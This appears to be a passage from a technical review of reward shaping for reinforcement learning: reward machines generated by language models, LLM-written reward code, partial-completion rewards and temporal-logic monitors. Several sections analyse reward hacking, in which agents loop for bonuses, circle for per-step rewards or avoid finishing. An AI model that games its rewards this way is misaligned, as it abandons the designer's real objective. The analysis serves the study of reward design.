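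An optional milestone is more dangerous because the agent may take a detour to reach it. Suppose the direct route to a goal takes 10 steps. Another route takes 20 steps and passes a milestone at step 10, where the machine gives a bonus of 0.2. The discount factor γ is again 0.99.

| | Direct route | Route past the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Base return | 0.99⁹ = 0.914 | 0.99¹⁹ = 0.826 |
| Discounted bonus | 0 | 0.2 × 0.99⁹ = 0.183 |
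| Combined return | 0.914 | 1.009 |

The agent takes the long route and loses about 0.09 of base return. Any bonus above about 0.096 has this effect. Both routes reach the goal, so the loss would again not appear in the success rate.

A language model can easily create such milestones, because it lists the stages it predicts a solution will have and may not account for shortcuts that some maps allow.

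### Testing ARM-FM's guarantee

In an appendix, Creus Castanyer and colleagues claim that a policy that is optimal with the machine is also optimal for the original task. They make two assumptions:

- No cycle in the machine has a positive total reward.
- The final reward, for reaching an accepting state, is greater than the total reward of any run that does not reach one.

Their proof sketch argues that the agent then has no reason to loop and will always head for an accepting state.

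The route past the optional milestone is a counterexample. It contains no cycle, and the final reward is five times the bonus, but the agent still takes the longer route. The sketch supports the claim that the agent will finish, but an agent that finishes can still be suboptimal when the base objective discounts later rewards.

The second assumption is also stricter than necessary. In Craftium, an agent that has already collected wood, stone and iron can earn more reward only by finding the diamond, so it would look for the diamond even if the final reward were much smaller than the earlier ones.

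The paper says that all of its machines meet the condition on cycles. Adding up the rewards printed in the appendix gives the following:

| Machine | Highest total for one cycle | Final machine reward | Earlier rewards, collected once |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | −0.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| UnlockToUnlock | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| KeyCorridor | no cycle | 0.5 | 0.55 |
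| Craftium | no cycle | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Meta-World | +0.2 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The Meta-World machine breaks the first assumption. It gives a reward of 0.2 when the gripper comes near the object and 0.4 when the gripper grasps it. If the gripper lets go, the machine deducts 0.4 and returns to its first state, so the agent keeps the 0.2 for approaching and can earn it again.

Suppose γ = 0.99 and each round takes three steps: approach, grasp and release. Repeating this forever gives a discounted return of about 6.9. This is more than the return from completing the task, which is at most 2.9 from the machine, plus 1 if that is the environment's reward for success. If each round takes ten steps, the loop gives only about 2.3, and an agent that can complete the task quickly gets more by completing it. Whether the error matters therefore depends on how quickly the gripper can open and close. Creus Castanyer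 and colleagues don't report that any agent learned the loop, and the high success rates on several tasks suggest that it was not common.

The machines for UnlockToUnlock, Craftium and KeyCorridor break the second assumption if only the machine's own rewards count. The UnlockToUnlock machine gives 0.3 when the agent enters the goal room and then stops, so if the ball is in that room, the agent can't collect the 1.0 for getting it. If the environment's reward counts as part of the final reward, the UnlockToUnlock machine satisfies the assumption, because that reward is 1. The Craftium machine does too if the environment gives more than 0.25 for the diamond. The KeyCorridor machine still breaks it, because it stops when the agent opens the red door, with up to 1.05 already collected, and the agent still has to reach the goal behind the door.

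The machine for KeyCorridor also has an optional stage. Once the agent has the key, it can go straight to the red door or first stand in the purple doorway for an extra reward of 0.25. If the remaining rewards add up to about 1.5, the agent would take a detour of up to about 18 steps to get it. On a map where the purple door is the only way out of the room with the key, the agent passes through it anyway and loses nothing.

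The Craftium machine contains a different kind of error. As printed, it attaches the rewards for stone, iron and diamond to transitions from u₀ to u₁, but those events cause transitions between later states. A program that followed the printed version would reward only the wood. The agent's success suggests that the program used the intended version. A check for positive cycles would not have caught the mistake.

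Creus Castanyer and colleagues describe the intermediate rewards as acting like potential-based shaping. The DoorKey machine is similar in that its rewards sum to zero around a cycle, but it omits the factor γ and does not subtract the bonuses at the end of the episode, so the theorem on safe shaping rewards does not cover it. The difference should matter little in DoorKey, since every successful route requires getting the key and opening the door.

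A designer can keep the generated states and transitions and replace only the rewards. For Meta-World, the potentials could be 0 at the start, 0.2 near the object, 0.6 after grasping it, 1.4 near the destination and 0 at the end of the episode. An agent that lets go of the object then loses the whole 0.6. The designer also has to remove the machine's final reward of 1.5, so that success earns only the environment's own reward.

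### ELLA's limit on the size of a bonus

A bonus can be safe without being potential-based if the designer limits it carefully. *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) gives an agent bonuses for completing simple instructions that may help with a harder one. For example, if the task is to put a red ball next to a green key, the agent may get a bonus for going to the red ball. One classifier detects when the agent completes a simple instruction, and another predicts whether that instruction is relevant to the task. The second classifier learns during training from the simple instructions that successful runs have in common.

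ELLA lets the agent earn the bonus λ for each simple instruction only once per episode, so it can't collect more by repeating one. If the agent completes the whole task, ELLA subtracts all the bonuses from the last reward, adjusting for the discount so that a successful run has exactly its base return. For example, if the agent earned a bonus of 0.05 10 steps before the end and γ = 0.99, ELLA subtracts 0.05 / 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.055.

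In the detour example, the subtraction would bring the long route's return back to 0.826, below the direct route's 0.914. ARM-FM's two assumptions do not provide this protection.

The third condition concerns runs that fail, which keep their bonuses. Mirchandani and colleagues require

λ < γᴴ r_H / |G|,

where H is the maximum number of steps, r_H is the reward for succeeding on the last possible step and |G| is the number of simple instructions. A failed run can collect at most |G| bonuses, so its total is always lower than the return for even the slowest success. An agent that can still solve the task therefore has no reason to settle for bonuses.

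This limit can be very low. One of Mirchandani and colleagues' tasks has H = 128, 36 simple instructions and γ = 0.99. A very quick success earns a reward of nearly 20, but success on the last step earns only 2, so the limit on λ is about 0.015. If the designer knows that an optimal agent needs at most 20 steps, they can use the reward for success at step 20, about 17.2, and the limit rises to about 0.39. Mirchandani and colleagues recommend using such knowledge, since a very small bonus may do little to help the learner.

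They could have subtracted the bonuses from failed runs as well, which would have kept the optimal policies the same without any limit on λ. They chose not to because every failed run would then have a return of zero, and they expected that to slow the agent's learning.

The last reward depends on which bonuses the agent received earlier, so the proof adds this history to the state. A reward machine could record the same history, but it would also have to track how long ago the agent received each bonus.

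The experiments used PPO in BabyAI, a set of grid worlds with written instructions, with three runs per method. ELLA learned faster than plain PPO when the task required moving one object next to another or fetching a key for a locked door. It made no difference on a set of tasks where most instructions were only slightly harder than going to an object. The gains were small in a set with more than 1.5 million possible instructions, where the agent rarely saw the same instruction twice and so had trouble learning which bonuses were relevant.

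### Failures in rewards written by language models

Other systems have a language model write the reward as ordinary code. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a single reward function for a whole task tends to become complicated and need human feedback or a long search. Its method splits the task into short subtasks and generates rewards for each one.

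In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied failures in reward code written by a language model. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 write a Python function that computes the reward and can store information within an episode, so it can record that the agent has already received a bonus, as a machine state would.

The PPO agents trained for 3,000 episodes with ten random seeds, each with its own generated function. In one version the language model wrote the function once, and in another it could revise it up to three times after short test runs. The table shows the percentage of successful episodes among the last 100, which measures performance on the base task.

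| Task | No added reward | Written once | Revised | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 5 × 5 | 99.8 | 85.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

The added reward helped most where the agent almost never succeeded without it. In the small DoorKey grid, where the agent already succeeded nearly every time, a function written once lowered the average score. Shaping also lowered the average in LavaGap, where the agent has to avoid lava, and in FourRooms. It is unclear from these scores whether shaping changed the optimal policy or only slowed learning, but in either case a generated reward can leave the agent worse at its original task after the same amount of training.

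No method, including the reward written by a person, exceeded 1% on BlockedUnlockPickup. ARM-FM's agent had solved this task, but it used a different algorithm and trained for 10 million steps, so the two results don't show that a machine is better than ordinary code.

Wang and colleagues found two common kinds of failure. In the first, which they call reward flooding, the agent receives so many small rewards along the way that they outweigh the reward for finishing. In the second, the language model gets facts about the environment wrong, for example by mixing up the numbers that stand for actions. Less often, the added rewards were too small to help.

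One function for the larger DoorKey grid gave 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded in only about 5% of episodes. With the paper's γ of 0.99, walking forward forever would earn a discounted total of 0.02 / 0.01 = 2, while the environment gives at most 1 for reaching the goal. Circling earns somewhat less than 2 because turns earn nothing, but large circles need few turns.

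Wang and colleagues consider per-step bonuses more dangerous than one-time milestone bonuses, because per-step bonuses can favour longer routes or delay the end of the episode.

To find these failures automatically, they trained an agent for 500 episodes and compared its combined reward with its success rate. If the average combined reward was above 0.5 and fewer than 20% of episodes succeeded, the program warned the language model about reward hacking and asked for a new function. The comparison is sensible, but the fixed thresholds caused false alarms. In an experiment with only three seeds, removing the warning raised the success rate on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%.

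The warning was worse for simulated running robots, where the environment rewards speed and no event counts as success, so the recorded success rate was always 0. The program therefore reported reward hacking every time, and the language model removed useful parts of the reward. A score for the base objective can detect distortion only if it measures that objective.

The improvement from revision may also have a simpler explanation, since the language model got a list of common failures to avoid only in the revised version. When Wang and colleagues gave the model only the numbers from the test runs, success fell to 68.6% in the larger DoorKey grid and 11.5% in KeyCorridor. When they restored the general list but not the specific diagnosis, success rose to 87.6% and 70.7%.

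They then gave both versions the same information and started each pair from the same function. They tested three language models on these two tasks, with ten seeds each. Claude Opus 5 improved from 84.2% to 99.9% on KeyCorridor after revision, while Haiku fell from 52.1% to 46.5%. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. Telling the language model in advance to avoid rewards on every step may therefore provide much of the benefit, although the experiment is too small to rule out a further gain from revision.

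In the larger DoorKey grid, the choice of generated function affected success more than the training seed did. Wang and colleagues trained each of five functions with each of five seeds and attributed 96% of the variation in success to the function, with an uncertainty range of 66% to 100%. This is a reason for caution about ARM-FM's MiniGrid and Craftium results, because the paper prints one machine per task and averaging over three training runs does not show how often a newly generated machine would work.

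### Comparing generated machines with an expert's

*RM-VLM* compares each generated machine with one written by an expert, which is a more direct test than having a language model judge it. A generated machine counts as correct only if it behaves the same way as the expert's on every sequence of events. The language model Gemma-4-31B wrote ten machines for each of 12 tasks. Of these 120 machines, 114 were correct and six were malformed. When the model received the expert's list of events, all 120 were correct.

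However, the agents trained on the expert's machines, so their results do not measure the effect of using generated ones. They completed 98% of episodes in a grid task with six objects, where no method without a machine exceeded 1%. The two results together make it plausible that an agent would do well with a correct generated machine. ARM-FM trains agents on generated machines but does not compare those machines with an expert's.

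*RM-VLM* uses potential-based shaping for intermediate rewards, instead of fixed bonuses like ARM-FM's. Adding an estimate of progress within each stage, made by a model that reads images, sped up early learning in some grid tasks but had little effect on final success. In one robot task, putting a cube in a drawer and opening a window, average success fell from 73% to 65% with the added estimate. The drop could be noise over five seeds, or a poor potential may have slowed learning.

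## Paying for partial completion when the whole task may fail

The language models in ARM-FM attached rewards to milestones so that the agent would learn to finish. A designer may also want to reward milestones because the agent might never finish. One of the rooms a robot has to visit may be locked, or noise in its motors may make the last stage fail. If the only reward is for completion, an agent that completed most of the task gets the same return as one that did nothing.

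In *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng (2025) give two reasons against rewarding an agent only for completing the whole task. The agent receives the reward so rarely that learning can take hundreds of thousands of episodes, and when it can't reliably finish the task, it has no incentive to complete the stages it can reach.

Potential-based shaping can help when the designer rewards partial completion to speed up learning. It cannot make partial completion count toward the objective, because its discounted rewards add up to the same total whether a run fails after three stages or immediately. If the designer wants a run that completes three stages to score higher than one that fails immediately, they have to change which policies are optimal.

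### Two routes through four stages

Suppose a task has four equal stages and no discounting. Route A finishes the task with probability 0.3 and otherwise completes one stage. Route B always completes three stages but never finishes.

| Reward | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for completion alone | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.25 for each stage | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.475 | 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 |

An agent that maximises the first reward takes route A, and one that maximises the second takes route B. If the stages are the four sections of a bridge, three sections are as useless as none, so the quarter points distort the objective. The agent on route B gives up a 30% chance of a working bridge, and its base return drops from 0.3 to 0.

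If the stages are parcels for four different houses, three deliveries are worth having. In that case, the reward for completion alone did not match what the designer wanted, and the quarter points correct it. Route B is better by 0.275 when measured by parcels. The learned policy is the same in both cases, so whether the added reward did harm depends only on the base objective.

Between these cases, the designer has to decide how much unfinished work is worth. If each completed stage of an unfinished task is worth w and a finished task is worth 1, route A is worth 0.3 + 0.7w and route B is worth 3w, so route B is better when w exceeds about 0.13.

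Work on robot planning offers two other ways to make this choice. Lacerda, Parker and Hawes, in *Optimal Policy Generation for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications*, rank the goals instead of giving each a numerical value. Their planner first maximises the probability of finishing, then maximises progress, then minimises the expected time or cost. It would choose route A even if that route finished only once in a thousand attempts. Lahijanian, Almagor and colleagues (2015), in *This Time the Robot Settles for a Cost*, let the user set costs, which the planner uses to compute how bad each violation is.

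### Distance to acceptance

Kwon and colleagues compute the credit for each stage from the automaton instead of asking the designer to set it. They use a measure of progress from later work by Lacerda and colleagues. The tasks are co-safe LTL formulas, meaning that a finite sequence of events is enough to satisfy them.

Let m be the number of kinds of event, so that there are 2ᵐ possible sets of events on each step. If n(q, q′) of these sets move the automaton from state q to state q′, the difficulty of that transition is

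h(q, q′) = log₂(2ᵐ / n(q, q′)).

A transition that half of the sets trigger has a difficulty of 1, and one that an eighth of them trigger has a difficulty of 3. The distance to acceptance d(q) is then:

- 0, if q is an accepting state;
- the smallest value of d(q′) + h(q, q′) over the possible next states q′, if q can still lead to an accepting state;
- m times the number of automaton states, if it cannot.

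In Kwon and colleagues' running example, an agent in a grid must collect an orange flag and a blue flag, in either order, while avoiding the yellow flag. The automaton has five states, which are a start state, one for holding only the blue flag, one for holding only the orange flag, an accepting state and a trap state for failure. Three kinds of event give eight event sets. Four of these contain the missing flag, so the distance with one flag in hand is log₂(8/4) = 1. The trap state has a distance of 3 × 5 = 15.

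The start state has a distance of 2 because two of the eight sets contain both orange and blue and lead straight to acceptance, with a difficulty of log₂(8/2) = 2. Collecting one flag first would give a distance of 3 + 1 = 4. But the flags are in different cells, so the agent can never collect both in one step and cannot follow the automaton's shortest path on this map.

The measure also depends on how many events the formula forbids. Suppose there are balls of six colours. "Touch red and no other colour" matches one of 64 event sets and has a difficulty of 6, while "touch blue" matches 32 and has a difficulty of 1. An agent could earn six times as much reward for the first stage as for the second, regardless of how the designer values them. A single number also loses detail, since having only the blue flag and having only the orange flag both count as a distance of 1. *Live LTL Progress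 Tracking* (2026) similarly objects that automaton states in general obscure much of how an agent meets a specification.

### Rewards that stop short of the best progress

The progression reward is the amount by which a transition reduces the distance:

R_pg = max{0, d(q) − d(q′)}, if the automaton cannot return from q′ to q, and 0 otherwise.

As with the fixed subtask bonuses in ARM-FM, no later deduction offsets this reward. The condition on returning prevents the agent from looping to earn it again.

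The hybrid reward adds a penalty for every step on which the automaton stays where it is. A weight η between 0 and 1 sets the balance:

R_hd = −η d(q), if q′ = q, and (1 − η) R_pg otherwise.

Kwon and colleagues compare three policies in the flag grid, with γ = 0.9 and a limit of 25 steps. The first collects a blue flag after 10 steps but cannot reach the orange flag in time. The second collects the orange flag after 16 steps and another blue flag 4 steps later, which completes the task. The third walks into the yellow flag after 5 steps, which ends the episode. The top row of the table shows the returns calculated from these step counts when only completion is rewarded.

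| Reward | Blue flag only | Both flags | Yellow flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for completion alone | 0 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Progression | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Hybrid, with η = 0.1 | −1.15 | −1.33 | −0.69 |

Of the three policies, the one with the highest discounted return under the progression reward collects one flag and never finishes the task. It earns a reward of 1 on the tenth step, which is discounted to 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39, while the finishing policy earns 0.9¹⁵ + 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.34. Discounting makes one early flag worth more than two late ones. This ranking is a distortion whether or not partial work has value, because the finishing policy collects more flags and also completes the task. Despite its faults, the reward for completion alone ranks the finishing policy first.

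The hybrid reward does worse because it makes failing the task the best policy. The agent loses 0.2 for each step it spends in the start state, and it can stop these losses by walking into the yellow flag. The trap's distance of 15 does not deter the agent, because R_pg cannot be negative and the episode ends before any penalty for staying in the trap applies.

A smaller penalty removes the incentive to fail. When η is below about 0.045, the blue-flag policy has a higher return than the yellow-flag policy. But no value of η makes the finishing policy the best of the three. It receives less progression reward than the blue-flag policy, and it incurs a larger total penalty because it spends longer in the start state.

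### One update of the distances

Kwon and colleagues attribute these failures to distances that may not match the difficulty of the transitions in the environment. Every N episodes during training, their adaptive method measures how often the agent completes the task and updates the distances if that rate is below a threshold λ.

The method groups the automaton states by their initial distance. In the flag task, group 0 contains the accepting state, group 1 the two states with one flag, group 2 the start and group 3 the trap. Let b be the lowest-numbered group that the current policy can reach. The update adds a constant θ > 1 to the distance of every state in group b and above.

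Suppose the agent has learned the blue-flag policy, so b = 1, and θ = 100:

| Automaton state | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|
| Both flags (accepting) | 0 | 0 |
| One flag | 1 | 101 |
| Start | 2 | 102 |
| Trap | 15 | 115 |

The adaptive progression reward for a transition is the larger of its original value and its value under the new distances. Reaching the first flag still gives 102 − 101 = 1, but reaching the second now gives 101. The finishing policy's return rises to 0.9¹⁵ + 101 × 0.9¹⁹, about 13.85, while the blue-flag policy's return stays at 0.39 and the yellow-flag policy's at 0.

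The adaptive hybrid reward also uses the new distances and divides η by θ at each update, which lowers η from 0.1 to 0.001 in this example. Without this division, the larger distances would greatly increase the penalty for staying still. The finishing policy now gets 12.97, compared with −0.52 for the blue flag and −0.35 for the yellow one.

These rewards change during training, but they are not the time-varying potentials of Devlin and Kudenko, and the agent keeps what it earns for each stage. Kwon and colleagues instead prove that if θ is large enough, then after a finite number of updates some optimal policy reaches the best group that any policy can reach.

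"Large enough" can be very large. The proof uses a worst case in which the agent makes the decisive progress only on the last of H steps, in a run with probability p. It then needs

θ > σ / (p γᴴ⁻¹),

where σ is the difference in return that the update has to overcome. With γ = 0.9 and H = 100, the bound is about 34,000 × σ / p.

The guarantee also does little to ensure reliability. A policy counts as reaching a group if it has any chance of doing so, so a policy that finishes once in a thousand attempts counts the same as one that finishes every time.

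With a progression reward of 1 for each stage, route A has an expected reward of 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.9 and route B has 3, so the agent first learns route B. That route never completes the task, and the update raises the reward for the last stage to 1 + θ. Route A's expected reward is now 1.9 + 0.3θ, which exceeds route B's 3 once θ is above about 3.7.

After the update, the method ranks the routes as a reward for completion alone would, which is right for the bridge but wrong for the parcels. Even if route A finished only 1% of the time, the method would rank it higher for any θ above 197, and Kwon and colleagues tested values of 2,000 and more. Partial work gets its full weight only when no route can finish, because the agent then never earns the enlarged reward and the rewards for earlier stages determine what it learns.

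### Results in feasible and infeasible tasks

The experiments used the office, the water world, HalfCheetah, and a taxi that has to pick up a passenger and drive to a destination in a 5 by 5 grid. Each had a deterministic version, a noisy version in which actions can go wrong, and an infeasible version in which the agent cannot complete some stage. For example, in the infeasible office an obstacle blocks the way in, and the infeasible water world has no blue balls.

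Kwon and colleagues used DQN in the office and taxi worlds, a variant called double DQN in the water world, and DDPG, which handles continuous actions, in HalfCheetah. They compared their rewards with QRM, CRM and HRM, all with automated shaping, and with a naive reward of 1 for any transition that reduces the distance. They ran each method ten times.

The learned policies were scored by success rate, which counts only full completion, and by normalised return, which measures partial progress using a separate test reward of 1 for each subgoal, such as getting the coffee. In the infeasible versions, the success rate is always zero, so only the normalised return can distinguish between policies.

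The paper gives most of its results as curves. In most deterministic environments, the adaptive rewards led to a success rate of 1 and the maximum return. Noise lowered the scores, but the adaptive rewards generally outperformed the other methods, and the adaptive hybrid reward did best overall.

The exception was the noisy office, where QRM and CRM scored higher. Kwon and colleagues suggest that their agent kept fetching coffee from the nearer station, which left it a longer route to the mail and the office. HRM takes the same detour, though here a single policy would be taking it.

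The naive reward did about as well as the adaptive ones in HalfCheetah, where the five subgoals are evenly spaced, but it was usually the worst method elsewhere.

The largest advantage appeared in the infeasible tasks, where QRM, CRM and HRM failed to learn effectively. Kwon and colleagues explain that automated shaping cannot distinguish good endings from bad ones. A simpler explanation is that when the only base reward is for completion and completion is impossible, every policy has a return of 0 and is therefore optimal. Safe shaping must keep all policies equally good in that case. The test then scored agents on stages that the baselines had no lasting reason to complete. The result supports rewarding stages when stages matter, but it does not show that the baselines learn their own objective poorly.

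Giving the baselines a reward of 1 for each stage would make the comparison fairer. Kwon and colleagues did this in the deterministic office and taxi worlds while keeping the automated shaping, and all three baselines got worse. They suspect that the shaping reward for breaking a rule partly caused this. But both tasks are feasible, so the test does not show how stage rewards would affect the baselines in the infeasible ones.

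The choice of settings also depends on whether the task is feasible, which the designer may not know. Long intervals between updates helped in feasible tasks, because the agent had more time to explore, but slowed learning in infeasible ones. Kwon and colleagues therefore recommend a smaller θ and more frequent updates if the task may be infeasible.

### Quantitative reward monitors

Instead of counting stages, a designer can also score how close each condition is to being met. In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2026), the labelling function returns a number between 0 and 1 for each condition. In cart-pole, for example, "balanced" is 1 when the pole is upright, 0.5 when it leans halfway to the limit of 0.209 radians, and 0 at the limit.

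A quantitative reward monitor combines these numbers according to the formula:

| Formula | Value |
|---|---|
| not a | 1 − a |
| a and b | the smaller of a and b |
| a or b | the larger of a and b |
| eventually a | the highest value of a so far |
| always a | the lowest value of a so far |

The monitor stores the running highs and lows in registers. At each step, it multiplies the formula's current value by a weight the designer chose and gives the agent the result as a reward. A Boolean monitor gives a reward only when the formula is true. If the agent violates a formula that expresses a safety condition, either kind of monitor stops all positive rewards for the rest of the episode.

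Taking the smaller value for "and" gives partial credit a different meaning from the one in Kwon and colleagues' work. Suppose the formula requires all four stages, and the agent on route B has completed three but not started the fourth. The smallest of 1, 1, 1 and 0 is 0, so the agent gets no credit. The designer can restore the quarter points by writing four separate formulas, each with a weight of 0.25, because the monitor adds up their rewards.

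Like the state of a reward machine, the registers hold information about the past that the policy may need as input. However, Adalat and Belardinelli's enlarged state includes the monitor's state but not the registers, and the monitor's state changes without reading any events. Their theorem that a policy over this enlarged state is sufficient therefore seems to require adding the registers to it.

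Adalat and Belardinelli tested the monitors in twelve environments, using Q-learning in the grids and PPO elsewhere. They compared a handcrafted reward (usually the environment's own) with rewards from a Boolean monitor and a quantitative monitor. They scored task completion from 0 to 100% at the end of each episode and hid the score from the agent. The extended version of the paper shows that in four environments even the quantitative monitor used yes-or-no conditions.

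| Environment | Graded conditions | Handcrafted reward | Boolean monitor | Quantitative monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | yes | 99.1 | 4.8 | 94.8 |
| Cart-pole | yes | 44.7 | 30.9 | 33.3 |
| Mountain Car | yes | 39.8 | 37.0 | 42.3 |
| Pendulum | yes | 74.4 | 45.0 | 72.1 |
| Bipedal Walker | yes | 16.8 | 7.4 | 14.4 |
| Lunar Lander | yes | 57.5 | 43.4 | 45.6 |
| Conveyor Belt | yes | 61.0 | 27.1 | 28.7 |
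| Sokoban | yes | 50.2 | 52.0 | 53.2 |
| Frozen Lake | no | 58.9 | 62.2 | 59.0 |
| Cliff Walking | no | 85.3 | 84.4 | 85.0 |
| Taxi | no | 71.2 | 46.5 | 52.8 |
| Island Navigation | no | 96.8 | 76.4 | 76.7 |

The quantitative monitor scored higher than the Boolean one in every environment except Frozen Lake. That exception does not fit the paper's claim that the quantitative monitor consistently matches or outperforms the Boolean one. The gain was largest in Acrobot, where the agent must swing a two-part pendulum up to a target height. The Boolean agents' rewards stabilized while their completion stayed below 5%, so a stable reward did not indicate success. The quantitative monitor clearly outperformed the handcrafted reward only in Mountain Car and Sokoban.

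These percentages are averaged over all of training, so they reflect both the speed of learning and the quality of the final policy. They also include partial credit. In cart-pole, the completion score averages the same two graded conditions that make up the monitor's reward. In Bipedal Walker, it measures whether the robot is upright and moving at a steady speed, but not whether it reaches the end of the course.

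Mountain Car shows how a graded score can hide failure. An underpowered car must rock back and forth in a valley until it can climb to a flag at position 0.5. The score rises linearly from 0 at position −1.2 to 1 at the flag, so a car that sits near the bottom of the valley, at about −0.5, scores 0.7 / 1.7, or 41%. All three averages are close to that, so the agents may hardly ever have reached the flag.

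The monitor's reward for this task also gives the agent an incentive to avoid finishing. The reward on every step is 50 times the highest progress so far, and reaching the flag ends the episode. An agent that has once come 90% of the way receives 45 on each later step, wherever it goes. With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, the discounted total of those rewards is 4,500, compared with a single reward of 50 for reaching the flag.

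The monitor for Acrobot has the same structure, yet agents trained with it still did far better than those trained with the Boolean monitor. A learner that rarely succeeds may gain more from frequent feedback than it loses from a misplaced optimum, at least early in training. An agent that swings hard enough to collect the larger rewards may also overshoot the target and finish the task by accident.

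Adalat and Belardinelli used yes-or-no conditions in most of the small grids because distances can mislead there. In Cliff Walking, the cells beside the cliff are close to the goal, so a reward for closeness draws the agent towards the edge. They conclude that the benefit of a quantitative monitor depends on how well the designer can measure progress in each environment.

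## Temporal-logic rules added to an existing reward, as advice or as a requirement

Adalat and Belardinelli computed the agent's whole reward from formulas. A designer can also keep the environment's reward and add a formula to supplement it. Suppose a cleaning robot earns a reward for each piece of trash it finds, and the designer adds the formula "always keep the person in sight". The formula is advice if the designer added it because trash tends to appear near people, and a requirement if the person needs watching.

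The robot's job also never ends, so the designer needs a way to measure reward over an endless run and a way to decide whether such a run satisfies a formula.

### Average reward instead of discounted return

In an endless task, a discount factor can make an agent give up larger later rewards for smaller early ones. Suppose the robot is in a room where it finds one piece of trash on every second step, starting now. A ten-step walk would take it to a room where it finds one on every step. With γ = 0.9, staying is worth 1/(1 − 0.9²), or about 5.3, and walking is worth 0.9¹⁰/(1 − 0.9), or about 3.5. The robot stays, although it would find trash twice as often in the other room.

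Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks*, therefore use the average reward per step:

ρ = the limit of E[r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁] / n as n grows.

Staying now scores 0.5 and walking scores 1, because the ten steps without trash make up a vanishing share of an endless run. For the same reason, a mistake that the robot makes only once doesn't affect the average, however serious it is.

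The learner in their experiments is R-learning, a relative of Q-learning for average reward. Undiscounted rewards would add up to infinity, so R-learning subtracts the average from each reward. After each step, it moves Q(s, a) by a fraction of the error

r − ρ + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

and uses the same error to adjust its estimate of ρ.

In the average-reward setting, shaping with a bounded potential that depends only on the state leaves every policy's average reward unchanged. The shaping reward is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without γ, and over n steps it sums to Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). Because Φ is bounded, this sum divided by n goes to 0 as n grows. In the discounted theorem, by contrast, shaping shifts every return by a constant.

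### Turning a formula into a potential

Jiang and colleagues compute the potential from the formula, so the designer does not have to choose a number for each state. Their program finds every pair of state and action from which the robot has no chance of violating the formula, provided it acts suitably afterwards. These pairs get a potential of C, and all other pairs get a lower one. In the cleaning task, C is 1 and the other potentials are minus the distance to the nearest safe state.

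The calculation accounts for future moves. If the person is visible but could step into a side room where the robot would lose sight of them, the robot's position is already outside the safe set. The program therefore needs a model of the possible moves but not of the rewards.

The method covers safety formulas, which a run can violate at a definite moment. Jiang and colleagues restrict it further to formulas of the form "always p", where p concerns only the current state. For other safety formulas, the potential would also depend on the automaton's state.

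Because the potential depends on the action, the shaping reward takes a different form:

F(s, a, s′) = Φ(s′, a*) − Φ(s, a),

where a* is the best action in s′ under the base reward. These terms cancel along the run of an optimal policy, but they need not cancel for other policies. Suppose a robot in a single state can work for a reward of 1 or idle for 0. The advice is correct and gives working a potential of 1 and idling a potential of −1. Working then earns a shaping reward of 1 − 1 = 0, and idling earns 1 − (−1) = 2. With a total of 2 for idling and 1 for working, an agent that simply maximised the shaped reward would idle forever, even though the advice was right.

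Jiang and colleagues avoid this by adding the potential back before the learner compares actions. In the example, the learned values are −1 for working and 0 for idling. Adding the potentials gives 0 and −1, so the robot works. They prove that this correction recovers an optimal policy for the base reward from the shaped values, whatever the potential. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, a base reward that does not depend on history, and a best average reward that is the same from every starting state. They say they are not looking for the optimal policy of the shaped problem.

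The theorem also uses a*, which the learner does not know during training. In practice, the learner substitutes the action that currently looks best after the correction. If Q̂ is the shaped estimate and Q = Q̂ + Φ is the corrected one, the learner's error then becomes

r − ρ + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

which is the error of plain R-learning. For a learner with a table, the whole method is therefore equivalent to plain R-learning with Φ added to its initial estimates, much as Wiewiora found for Q-learning. This means that the shaped learner is only as sure to converge as R-learning itself.

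### Correct, incomplete and wrong advice

Jiang and colleagues compared their shaped learner with plain R-learning and with a shield, a method from 2018 that blocks actions that would violate the formula. They scored all three on the environment's average reward. In each task they tried a formula that suited the environment and one that was partly wrong:

| Task | Formula | Why following it strictly is not optimal |
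|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | Always stay in the kitchen | The corridor also needs cleaning |
| Cleaning | Always keep the person in sight | The best policy stays in the corridor when the person leaves |
| Cart-pole | Keep the cart within 2 units of the centre | The cart earns rewards up to 2.4 units away |
| 6 × 6 grid | Move only down or right | A wall blocks the way from some cells |

When only the kitchen needed cleaning, the shielded robot did well from the start. The shaped robot soon caught up, and both learned much faster than plain R-learning. When parts of the corridor also needed cleaning, the shielded robot still started well but never discovered them. The shaped robot did better than plain R-learning early on and eventually learned to sweep the corridor. These results are averages over 100 runs.

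Following the person was harder. When trash appeared only where the person was, neither the shaped nor the plain learner reached the best average reward in 100,000 steps. Both kept trying random actions throughout, and a single one could make the robot lose sight of the person. The shield prevented such actions. When the corridor also got dirty, the shielded robot followed the person into a side room and missed the rewards in the corridor, while the shaped robot learned to stay in the corridor.

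For cart-pole, Jiang and colleagues removed the rule that ends an episode when the pole falls, so the agent had to swing the pole back up. In most trials, plain R-learning failed to keep the cart in the rewarded range. Shaping and shielding both helped a lot, but when the range was 2 units, the shielded agent earned less than the shaped one. In the grid, the potential computed from the formula worked about as well as a handcrafted one based on distance, with or without the wall.

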